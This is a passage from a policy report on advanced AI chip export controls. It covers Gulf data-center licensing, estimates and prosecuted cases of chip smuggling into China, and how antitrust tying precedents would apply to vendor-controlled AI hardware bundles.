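G42 and Core42 also have to become American companies by the April deadline or apply for approval again. Like the November rule's exemption, this condition depends on where a company is based, not on who holds the administrator rights. But moving its headquarters would give US courts and regulators more power over G42, which would help if they needed its records.

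The deadline may be more useful than the change of nationality. It works somewhat like an expiring license on a chip, because the permission lapses if BIS does nothing. BIS could use it to ask G42 for a full list of customers and an outside audit before granting more access. But a lapse would stop only new shipments, as would the loss of validated end-user status.

### What has been delivered

The announced numbers are mostly upper limits and plans. Microsoft says it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, but much less is publicly known about the chips that G42 and Humain run themselves.

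In October 2026, Humain announced plans for up to 84 megawatts of new capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips, with the first installations planned for the last quarter of 2026 and others in 2027. An unnamed American customer will take 50 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If every chip uses the same amount of power, that customer will get about 16,000 of them:

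50 ÷ 84 × 27,000 ≈ 16,000

The customer's name matters because an American cloud company might run the machines itself or rent computing power from Humain. US officials presumably know which, but the public does not.

Humain has named Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, as the first customer for its planned campus at Neom, in northwestern Saudi Arabia (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). Nebius rents computing power to other companies, so Humain may not know the final users, just as some supercomputer exporters did not know who was buying from their resellers.

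The Gulf's plans also depend heavily on one supplier. Hancock (2026) warned in November that turmoil at Nvidia could complicate those plans (*Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

There is little published evidence of whether anyone has misused chips in these data centers or diverted them. That may be because the controls work, because the data centers are too new, or because nobody has looked closely. In 1997, the Commerce Department's records would have given little sign of the computers in the Russian laboratories.

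### The two episodes compared

| | Supercomputers, 1984–2002 | AI data centers since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who watched | The buyer's security staff, sometimes with the exporter's guidance, and occasional US visitors | The operator, which may be an American cloud company, G42 or Humain. BIS can inspect and require reports |
| What they could see | Users, programs and logs on paper, but mostly the machine's location in practice | Customers and chip use, plus prompts and answers if the operator hosts the model |
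| What the penalty was | Fines and the loss of future licenses | The same, plus loss of preapproved status, contract penalties in Microsoft's case, and closed accounts where an American company is the operator |
| How long the supplier's lead lasted | Several years over foreign makers, but about two years before a given model became hard to control, by Stanford's estimate | Not yet known |
| What came to light | 21 computers in two Russian weapons laboratories and the possible diversion of two more | Little public evidence so far |

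The main improvement since 1996 is that American cloud companies run some of the exported computers themselves. An exporter then lost most of its power over a computer once the buyer had it, but Microsoft can see which accounts are using its Emirati data centers and close an account the same day. The United States largely loses these advantages when G42 or Humain runs the data center, and must again rely on the buyer's reports, American inspectors and the threat of withholding the next shipment.

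That threat is strongest while the buyer still prefers American chips to any others. The supercomputer controls weakened as faster processors became ordinary goods. Nvidia renews its lead by releasing faster chips every year or two, which gives buyers a reason to comply until the next generation arrives. But because of those releases, a chip that is closely supervised today may be unremarkable in five years, so a supervision system that takes three years to set up would be useful for only two.

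The Gulf's terms changed much faster than the technology did. The supercomputer limits rose because the government believed it could no longer enforce them, but the UAE got license-free access largely for diplomatic reasons, while Nvidia's newest chips were still scarce. An American vendor can keep running a data center through such a change because it controls the data center through its administrator rights. The conditions on G42's own chips last only as long as Washington is willing to enforce them, and the April 6, 2027, deadline will be an early test of that willingness.

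## How have AI chips been diverted, and would bundling have prevented it?

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If vendor-run data centers had been the only way to get access to the chips, most of this smuggling would have been stopped, because the buyers would never have held them. These data centers would have done much less about Chinese companies that obtain computing power through foreign affiliates or rent it outside China.

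### How many chips

CNAS (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a model of two kinds of smuggler, shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on. CNAS ran the model many times with different assumptions, based where possible on press reports. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired for training that year, though the share could have been as low as 1 percent or as high as 40 percent.

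The newest full estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (a B200 counts as a little more than two) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. The first added up the known allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted the total for error, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each one sold. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close given that the trade is secret.

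But the allegations are concentrated in two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the total:

(141,000 + 111,000) ÷ 282,000 ≈ 0.89

The quantities in both cases are still unproven. The share of smuggling that comes to light is also a guess, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total is a quarter larger than what investigators and journalists have found if they have found 80 percent of it, and ten times what they found if they have found 10 percent. The published estimates agree with each other partly because they are not fully independent. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model.

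Customs data offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Innocent differences in how the two customs services record goods are unlikely to explain all of this gap of more than $3 billion.

Nvidia long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. It also argued that building data centers from smuggled chips made no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia serviced only authorized products. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he did believe smuggling was happening. Huang maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its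 chips move through the supply chain. His claim about control is largely true of chips sold outright, and it supports the case for vendor control.

### Resale through intermediaries

The best-documented smuggling case is Operation Gatekeeper, described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, as did Hsu's Houston company, Hao Global. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Wire transfers from China provided more than $50 million of the funding. The government seized over $50 million in chips and cash and charged two other men, whose cases were pending when the department announced the operation in December 2025.

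In a much larger case, prosecutors allege that people connected with Super Micro sold $2.5 billion worth of its servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI points out that the indictment traces only $510 million worth to China. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the charges became public.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that as of December 1, Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, had pleaded guilty to four counts in the case and agreed to give information. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, had pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant was at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

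The case is a reason to doubt inspections. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, but prosecutors allege that the working servers had already gone to China. A signed report from each chip would have been much harder to fake.

Such a check would have helped more in the Super Micro case than in Operation Gatekeeper. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the Super Micro chips were B200s, which Nvidia's software can verify, unlike the H100s and H200s that Hsu dealt in. If the manufacturer had built in an expiring license, either kind of chip would have stopped working within weeks of reaching China unless someone there bypassed the license.

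A vendor-run data center would have given the front company nothing to resell, but the vendor's own staff would have controlled the hardware, and they are not always trustworthy. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and employees of Super Micro, over the illegal sale of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called the manager the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers, 74 of which they allege reached China. Stealing servers from a running data center would be harder than redirecting a shipment, since customers would notice the missing machines, but a vendor would still need to watch its employees.

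Operation Gatekeeper also shows a gap in the proposal. According to the complaint against one of the two other men, intermediaries obtained chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. A rule that all exports must be vendor-controlled would not apply to a sale that the seller believes is domestic. Smugglers could keep buying chips inside the United States unless the government also restricted outright sales there, which none of the proposals suggests.

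### Purchase by offshore affiliates

A Chinese company may not need to smuggle chips if a subsidiary in another country can buy and use them there. Since November 2023, the US has required a license to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. But for about a year, exporters had reason to wonder whether this requirement still applied.

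In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the license requirement into a new section of the regulations. That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which BIS issued on May 31, 2026, states that it did.

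The guidance also let "bona fide" data center operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) note in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS did not define the term, so an affiliate that had bought chips during the year of confusion might be able to keep them. If those chips had been in a vendor-run data center, the vendor could have ended the affiliate's access on the day of the guidance.

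The requirement applies only to chips leaving the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia (reported in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026).

#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, is the best-known example of how hard it can be to tell who a company is buying chips for. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. Most came from the US branch of a Chinese company that Washington had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware.

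By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia had seen machines equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so are unaccounted for and might be in China, in storage, or in a data center that Nvidia did not visit. Huang testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips.

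US officials opened an investigation in 2024. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months later, along with related companies and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

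The allegations against Megaspeed are serious but unproven. US officials suspect that it helped move chips to China, but *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS cites only a "significant risk" of diversion in the Entity List rule and does not assert that any took place. Separately, Megaspeed may have broken the law if it bought chips on behalf of a Chinese company, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Singaporean and American investigations are continuing, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

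If Nvidia or an American cloud company had run these data centers, it would have known where all 136,000 chips were. Megaspeed would have been a tenant, and the vendor could have closed its account in June 2025. Instead, the no-sell decision and the Entity List restricted new supplies but left Megaspeed with the chips it already had.

The vendor might still have had trouble finding out whom Megaspeed was serving. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are". According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, he also had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, which puts Nvidia's independence from Megaspeed in doubt. Whether or not that affected Nvidia's checks, a government that relied on vendors to supervise their customers would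 need conflict-of-interest rules, as it has for auditors.

### Renting in a third country

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data and used Nvidia chips in data centers there to build AI models, which they planned to take home. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Malaysia's government then began checking whether a Chinese company was getting around US rules, according to Fortune (2025).

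If the company only rented the chips, it may not have broken any US export rule, because renting was generally lawful until November 2026. INF Tech and Tencent used the same gap in the rules. Critics consider such rentals a loophole because they give a Chinese developer much the same computing power as smuggled chips would, though the operator can cut off access.

The rental market is far larger than the smuggling trade. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025, and that about 9 million are available to rent. That is nearly 14 times Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China. Chinese customers surely rent only a fraction of the 9 million, but 8 percent would exceed the smuggling estimate.

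A location check would not have affected any of these rentals. Vendor control mostly makes a rental rule easier to enforce, so it could have prevented little before the rule existed.

### Three routes and five forms of export

The table assumes that any technical lock works and that the vendor is willing to act on what it finds.

| Form of export | Resale into China | Purchase by an offshore affiliate | Rental in a third country |
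|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Sale with a license or location check | A location check reveals it. An expiring license stops the chips later | A location check makes no difference. The issuer can refuse to renew a license once it learns who owns the buyer | Same as for an affiliate, once the issuer learns who the tenant is |
| Sealed appliance | Reveals it, if the box must connect or a technician visits | The vendor can disable the box once it learns who owns the buyer | Largely stops it, because the buyer cannot open accounts for others |
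| Vendor-run data center in the buyer's country | Stops it, apart from theft by insiders | Stops the purchase, but the affiliate can become a tenant | Reveals customers who use their own names, and can miss those who don't |
| Hosted service from abroad | Stops it | Same as for a vendor-run data center | Same as for a vendor-run data center |

Vendor-run data centers are a very effective way to keep hardware out of China, but a rather poor way to detect customers who disguise their identity. The sealed appliance is surprisingly effective at preventing diversion through rental, but only because it is less useful to every customer. A hospital can run a scan-reading tool on it, but a local cloud company could not build a business on it.

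Vendor-run data centers might also make remote access easier. A smuggler has to find chips, pay for them in advance and get them into China, where Nvidia won't repair them. A tenant hiding its identity needs only an account, and each new American data center in Southeast Asia adds capacity it could try to rent. It is unclear how often this happens, because successful cases don't become public.

The disguised tenant does get less for its trouble. Suppose a smuggler obtains 1,000 chips that last four years, while a tenant rents 1,000 and the vendor finds it out after six months. The tenant has had only an eighth as much computing:

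6 months ÷ 48 months = 0.125

The tenant could open another account under a different name, but it would have to disguise itself again, and the interruption would delay its training run. Getting smugglers to rent chips instead would therefore be an improvement, provided that vendors detect them within months rather than years.

### Would buyers with something to hide go elsewhere?

A government that merely preferred vendor-controlled exports would do little to stop this diversion, because the front company in the Super Micro case would have kept buying servers outright. To stop smugglers, the government would have to block outright sales wherever they get their chips. Even then, smugglers would look for used chips, older stock or another supplier.

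The best evidence that they would do so comes from a ban on a different product. In April 2025, the United States began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found a flourishing trade in banned chips over the following months, and one distributor said there was no shortage of stock. Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July.

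This suggests that buyers who lose a legal supply turn to an illegal one, but it is only one episode. The powerful B200 was becoming available at about the same time, so some of the extra smuggling might have happened anyway. The ban also took a product away from Chinese buyers without offering a replacement, whereas a bundles-only policy would still let legitimate buyers rent computing power.

Some buyers clearly want the hardware even when they can rent. CNAS cites a smuggler who reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s in servers for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, that money would have paid for more than two years of use:

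$50,000 ÷ $2.50 = 20,000 hours ≈ 2.3 years

The buyer may have wanted privacy, or a chip that no American company could switch off. Or it may just have planned to use the chips for four years, in which case buying could have been cheaper than renting. A military laboratory would probably care more about privacy than price, so the users who most worry US officials may be the least likely to switch to renting.

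Chips already sold would keep the illegal trade going for some time. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is only about 3 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. If the United States stopped all outright sales, smugglers could match their total so far by obtaining another 3 percent of that stock. Higher prices would also tempt more owners and vendor employees to sell.

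Other suppliers were a poor substitute in the years these estimates cover. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models built exclusively in China by 2025 with known hardware had used Chinese chips. Displacement would therefore be substantial at first but should weaken as the old chips wear out and fall behind new ones, unless Chinese chips improve fast enough to replace them.

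## What do tying cases say about bundles defended as necessary for control or safety?

Courts have mostly rejected control and safety as reasons for making customers take one product to get another, usually because the seller could have protected itself while leaving them free to buy elsewhere. This is less of a problem for vendor-controlled AI exports than it sounds, because a vendor can defend a location check, or the power to close an account, much more easily than a rule that buyers must run only its own models.

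### When is a tie unlawful?

Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes another from the same seller. The leading American case is the US Supreme Court's *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 et al. v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans let only one firm of anesthesiologists work in its operating rooms, and Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist whom it had turned away, sued. Under the Court's opinion, a tie is illegal "per se", without any study of its actual effects on the market, if four conditions hold:

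1. There are two products, in the sense that enough buyers want to choose the second separately from the first.
2. The seller has market power over the first product.
3. It uses that power to force buyers to take the second, which they did not want or might have bought elsewhere.
4. The tie affects a substantial volume of trade.

Hyde met the first condition, since patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anesthesiologist. But 70 percent of the parish's patients went to other hospitals, so the Court would not infer market power. Hyde then had to prove that the contract had actually harmed competition, but could not. The Court also stressed that selling things as a package is normally lawful. For example, a grocer may refuse to sell flour without sugar if other shops nearby sell flour by itself.

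In 1984, the Court presumed that a patent gave its owner market power. It dropped that presumption in 2006, which helps chip makers because their products contain many patented parts.

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids a company from abusing a dominant position. In a tying case, the authorities must generally show that the company dominates the market for the first product, that the second is a separate product, that customers cannot get one without the other, and that the practice could shut out competitors. The company may then try to show that the practice is objectively justified.

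The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) set out its current approach to tying cases. Dominance is generally unlikely below a 40 percent market share, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). An earlier draft would have presumed that certain ties harm competition. Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2024), in *The European Commission's Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses*, accepted such presumptions for some practices but opposed one for tying. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* describes a partial retreat from this approach. The guidelines bind only the Commission, but national courts may follow them, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines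 on the assessment of abuse*.

### IBM's punch cards

In the 1930s, IBM leased machines that sorted and counted data on punched cards. It could end the lease if a customer used anyone else's cards. The Supreme Court held in 1936 that this condition violated the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law.

A tie like this can measure how much each customer uses the machine. IBM sold about 3 billion cards a year for about $3.2 million, or roughly a dollar per thousand. Suppose two firms lease the same machine for the same rent, and one runs 100,000 cards a month while the other runs a million. At a dollar per thousand, the first pays IBM $100 for cards and the second pays $1,000. If the price of the cards includes a large profit, IBM earns more from the customer that uses the machine more, without inspecting anything.

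IBM could also have learned from card sales how heavily each machine was used, though not what the customer was counting. Cloud companies can learn about as much from chip-hours. But a modern vendor can measure use directly with software, so it does not need a tie for this purpose. A vendor that claimed it had to sell its own models to monitor its chips would have a weak case.

IBM's stated reason for the tie was quality. Poorly made cards could cause stray electrical contacts and false results that were hard to trace, and customers might blame the machine. Stone accepted that the cards had to meet precise specifications. But other companies could make suitable cards, and the US government was already making its own under a special lease that charged it 15 percent more rent. By the Court's arithmetic, this saved the government money only if it could make the cards for less than 55 percent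 of IBM's price:

15% of yearly machine receipts: 0.15 × $9.71 million ≈ $1.46 million

as a share of yearly card receipts: $1.46 million ÷ $3.19 million ≈ 46%

Justice Stone suggested that IBM could warn customers about bad cards, or lease its machines on condition that any cards used in them met its specifications. In Jefferson Parish, the Court noted that it had uniformly rejected quality defenses of this kind, because specifications in a contract are generally enough to protect quality without a tie.

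An AI vendor could similarly let a data center run any model that came with an approved filter, kept logs and reported incidents. But the vendor would have a stronger argument for requiring its own models than IBM had for requiring its own cards, because there is no test of a model's safety comparable to measuring a card's thickness.

### A defense that expired

The best precedent for supporters of bundles involves cable television. In 1950, residents of Lansford, Pennsylvania, could not receive television because of the town's location, but a hilltop about a mile away had a signal. Jerrold Electronics built them a shared antenna with cables running into town. Hundreds of other communities soon wanted one, and many of the people who approached Jerrold had no technical background.

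From May 1951 to March 1954, Jerrold sold this equipment only as a complete system and only with a service contract. Van Dusen (1960), in *United States v. Jerrold Electronics Corporation*, found that Jerrold had enough market power for the per se rule to apply, since it had installed at least three-quarters of the country's systems. He still agreed to hear its reasons for bundling. The equipment was sensitive, and Jerrold was still modifying it. Customers often paid only if the system worked. Some had already tried to build systems from Jerrold's standard parts, with poor results. Specifications of the kind Stone recommended were impractical because nobody yet knew enough to write them.

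Van Dusen therefore held that both requirements were reasonable when Jerrold introduced them but became unlawful at some point as the industry settled down. Jerrold had to prove how long its reasons had lasted, and it could not, even though it had dropped the policy region by region. Van Dusen never said when the defense stopped applying. The US Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in a few lines in *Jerrold Electronics Corp. v. United States* (1961).

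Jerrold also argued, unsuccessfully, that it needed the bundle to recover its investment. Its best product was the equipment at the antenna site, but most of the profit was in the amplifiers along the cable. Its president complained that rivals who sold only amplifiers were "picking our brains". Van Dusen sympathized but thought that Jerrold could recover its investment by charging more for the antenna equipment. A chip maker that defended a bundle as the way to pay for its safety research would probably get the same answer.

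An AI vendor could use Jerrold's successful argument for something new, such as the first national data centers with untested monitoring hardware. It would need to plan for the defense to end, perhaps by promising to review the requirement every year and publishing specifications as soon as it could write them. The biggest vendors would have a weaker case, because Jerrold had staked nearly everything on one product and might have been destroyed by a wave of failures, while Nvidia would be in no such danger. The Supreme Court has also been cautious about this defense, and in Jefferson Parish it assumed, without deciding, that the defense exists.

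### Safety in Europe: nail guns and milk cartons

Hilti, a Liechtenstein toolmaker, made nail guns that fired nails into concrete and steel. In the 1980s, it refused to sell some customers cartridges for these guns unless they also bought its nails. It argued that rival nails were dangerous and that it had a duty of care to users. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected this argument in 1991. Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. The court held that it is not a dominant company's role to remove products it considers dangerous from the market on its own initiative. The European Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994.

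Tetra Pak made the same kind of argument about public health, saying that a badly made carton could make people ill. It held about 90 percent of the European market for machines that fill sterile cartons with long-life milk, and it required customers to fill only Tetra Pak cartons. In *Tetra Pak International SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the Court of First Instance found that the company could protect the public by telling customers exactly what specifications a carton had to meet. The court upheld a fine of 75 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro.

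Tetra Pak's contracts had much in common with vendor control. The Commission objected to 27 clauses, all of which appeared in the Italian contracts.

| Tetra Pak's clause | Closest equivalent for AI hardware |
|---|---|
| The customer may not move the machine | Location checks |
| The customer may not modify it | Locked firmware |
| Only Tetra Pak may maintain and repair it | The vendor keeps administrator rights and update keys |
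| The customer sends a monthly report | Telemetry |
| Tetra Pak may inspect without notice | Unannounced site visits |
| Resale needs Tetra Pak's consent | Approval of later owners and tenants |
| Only Tetra Pak cartons may go into the machine | Only the vendor's models may run on the chips |

The court agreed with the Commission that these clauses together were meant to make customers dependent on Tetra Pak for the life of the machine. It added that the clauses other than the carton tie could be abusive on their own, partly because they gave Tetra Pak control over its customers' activities. A dominant vendor that copied the whole list into a European contract would take a serious legal risk.

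The vendor could answer that its clauses served a different purpose from Tetra Pak's, whose monthly reports and inspections helped it protect its sales of cartons, which made up about 90 percent of its turnover. A vendor that used the same powers to find smuggled chips, and let customers run any lawful model, would not be shutting out a rival. Its position would be stronger still if a public authority had asked for the checks, since Hilti lost partly because it acted as its own safety regulator.

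### Vendors that would only lease

The United Shoe Machinery Corporation supplied most of America's shoe factories with machines, and it leased its most important ones but would not sell them. According to a 1914 congressional report, which the US Supreme Court quoted in Jefferson Parish, if a shoemaker installed one machine from an independent company, United could take back all of its own and wreck the business. The Supreme Court struck down United's most restrictive lease terms in 1922, but United kept leasing its machines.

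In 1953, Charles Wyzanski, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that United Shoe Machinery's leases had helped it keep an unlawful monopoly. The leases ran for ten years and required factories to use each machine to full capacity if they had the work. United didn't charge separately for repairs, which left little room for independent repair firms. Because it never sold these machines, no second-hand ones competed with its new ones.

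Wyzanski declined to break up the company, but he shortened the leases and ordered United to offer for sale any type of machine that it leased. In the *IBM 1956 Consent Decree* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1956), IBM accepted a similar duty to sell machines that it normally only leased.

These remedies run counter to the strong version of vendor control, under which nobody abroad could buy a chip outright. They also removed what supporters like best about renting, which is that vendors like United and IBM kept title to their machines and could take them back. But neither case makes leasing unlawful in general. Wyzanski objected to how a company with more than three-quarters of the market had used its leases, and a smaller vendor would run little risk by offering only rentals.

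### What lock-in is worth

A vendor with little power over new customers may still have a good deal over existing ones. In the 1980s, Kodak, which competed with Xerox and others in selling photocopiers, stopped selling spare parts to independent repair firms, so owners had to use Kodak's own repair service. Kodak argued that it could not exploit owners because buyers would find out and choose other copiers. Despite that argument, the Supreme Court refused in 1992 to dismiss the repair firms' case. Owners who had already bought an expensive copier could not easily switch, and many buyers could not work out what lifetime repairs would cost when they bought the machine. A jury later found against Kodak.

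Suppose a hospital uses one vendor's AI system and a rival offers an equally good one for 20 a year. Moving would cost the hospital 30, for transferring data, retraining staff and testing the new system. Over five years, the rival would cost:

5 × 20 + 30 = 130

The current vendor can therefore charge up to 130 ÷ 5 = 26 a year before leaving pays. In general, ignoring interest:

highest yearly price = rival's price + moving cost ÷ years of use

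If the hospital planned to replace the system in two years anyway, the limit would be 20 + 30 ÷ 2 = 35. The vendor could also use its advantage to impose worse terms instead of a higher price. If the hospital would pay up to 6 a year to avoid stricter filters or more intrusive monitoring, it would still accept them at a price of 20.

Buyers who expect to be overcharged later can protect themselves. A hospital that expected to overpay by 6 a year for five years would ask for a discount of 30 at the start, and a vendor facing real competition would have to give it. Many lower courts have therefore limited the Kodak ruling to sellers that change their terms after customers have bought, or that hide the later costs. AI vendors may well fall into that group, because buyers can't negotiate a discount for restrictions that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic can narrow special access at its sole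 discretion, and the Commerce Department took a model away from foreign customers in June 2026 with hardly any warning.

### Software that comes as one piece

A vendor may say that its layers are a single product, as Microsoft did about Windows and its browser, Internet Explorer. In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington found that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly in operating systems, partly by mixing the browser's code with Windows code and by leaving the browser out of the tool for removing unwanted programs. Microsoft claimed that integration brought benefits but did not support that claim for either of these choices.

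The court was more lenient about a third choice, which was to have Windows sometimes open Internet Explorer even if the user had picked another browser. Microsoft gave specific technical reasons, such as a help system that needed features the rival browser lacked, and the government did not rebut them. A vendor that wants to integrate its chips, software and safety filters would do well to record the engineering reason for each connection between them.

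The court also declined to apply the per se rule to the claim that Microsoft had tied the browser to Windows, because judges had little experience with this kind of platform software and combining functions might help users. The court sent the claim back for a fuller weighing of harms and benefits, and the government then dropped it. The vendor of an AI platform would have a good argument for the same treatment in an American court.

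### The economists' case for bundles

Judges have become more tolerant of bundles largely because of economists. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde*, O'Connor (1984) and three other justices wanted to abandon the per se rule for tying and weigh a tie's economic benefits against its harms. The most obvious benefit of a bundle is that one company tests the parts together and has to fix them when they fail, so a hospital with a broken system doesn't have to deal with a chip maker that blames the software company.

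Another benefit is a lower price when two sellers each have market power. Suppose buyers need both a chip and its control software, production costs nothing, and the number of systems sold is 100 minus the total price. If separate monopolists sell the two parts, each does best by charging half of what remains after the other's price:

chip price = (100 − software price) ÷ 2, and the reverse for software

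The chip seller and the software seller each charge about 33, so a system costs 67 and they sell 33 systems. A single company selling both would charge 50 for the pair and sell 50. Buyers would pay less, and combined profit would rise from about 2,222 to 2,500, because a company that sells only chips ignores the sales that the software seller loses when chip prices are high.

Metering can also help some buyers. If IBM had charged everyone the same high rent and sold cards at cost, a small firm might not have been able to afford a machine.

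Economists associated with the University of Chicago have argued that a monopolist usually has nothing to gain by tying. It can already charge as much as buyers will pay for the first product, and forcing an inferior second product on them only lowers that amount. Later work found exceptions. A tie can deprive rivals of the sales they need to cover their fixed costs, so they may leave the market or never enter it.

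For AI, the price argument is strongest where both layers have a dominant seller. It is much weaker for a bundle of Nvidia chips and an American model. Several developers sell good models and others give them away, so there may be little markup on the model to remove. The argument that one company should answer for the whole system applies in either case, but it supports offering a package rather than refusing to sell the parts separately.

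### How an AI bundle would fare

Market power depends on which company leads the bundle. Nvidia supplies well over half of the world's AI computing power, so the EU could plausibly find it dominant. Amazon, the largest cloud company, has a little under a third of the world cloud market, about the share that was too small to show market power in Jefferson Parish. Authorities might define a narrower market, such as computing on the newest chips in one country, where a cloud company's share could be much higher.

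Chips, cloud services and models are fairly clearly separate products, since many customers buy each from a different company. The Commerce Department now accepts export proposals that do not cover the full stack. But a built-in control, such as a location check, is harder to call a separate product because hardly anyone shops for one. A chip maker that includes it is probably selling one product, a chip with an unpopular feature.

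The remaining question, which decided most of the older cases, is whether the vendor could have achieved the same safety with less restriction.

| What the vendor requires | Is it likely to count as a tie? | A less restrictive way to a similar result |
|---|---|---|
| A location check or expiring license in each chip | Probably not | Hardly any, beyond collecting less data |
| The vendor's staff do all maintenance | Possibly, since independent firms could do it | Certify independent technicians |
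| Computing power for rent only, with no chips for sale | Not by itself, but risky for a dominant vendor | Sell chips with checks and a right to inspect |
| Only the vendor's models may run | Yes, if the vendor has market power | Set safety requirements that any model can meet |

Some of these alternatives are less safe, because a buyer that owns its machines can forge readings or break a lock, which it could not do in the vendor's data center. If a buyer has links to a foreign military, a vendor could reasonably argue that selling it chips with checks is not an adequate substitute for renting. That argument would be harder to make about a German hospital, so the vendor should match the restriction to the risk instead of using the same contract worldwide.

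### Buyers abroad and US law

American antitrust law would seldom help a foreign buyer who objected to a bundle. The part of the Clayton Act that IBM broke covers only goods for use "within the United States". The Sherman Act is broader, but the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 limits its application to export business. The conduct must have a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on trade inside the United States, on imports, or on an American exporter's business, and the claim must arise from that effect. In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled under this law against foreign companies that had overpaid a price-fixing cartel for vitamins, because their losses abroad were independent of any harm in America.

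A Malaysian bank that had to take an American cloud service to get American chips would therefore probably lose in a US court. But an American software company that the same bundle shut out of Malaysia could have a claim for the damage to its own exports.

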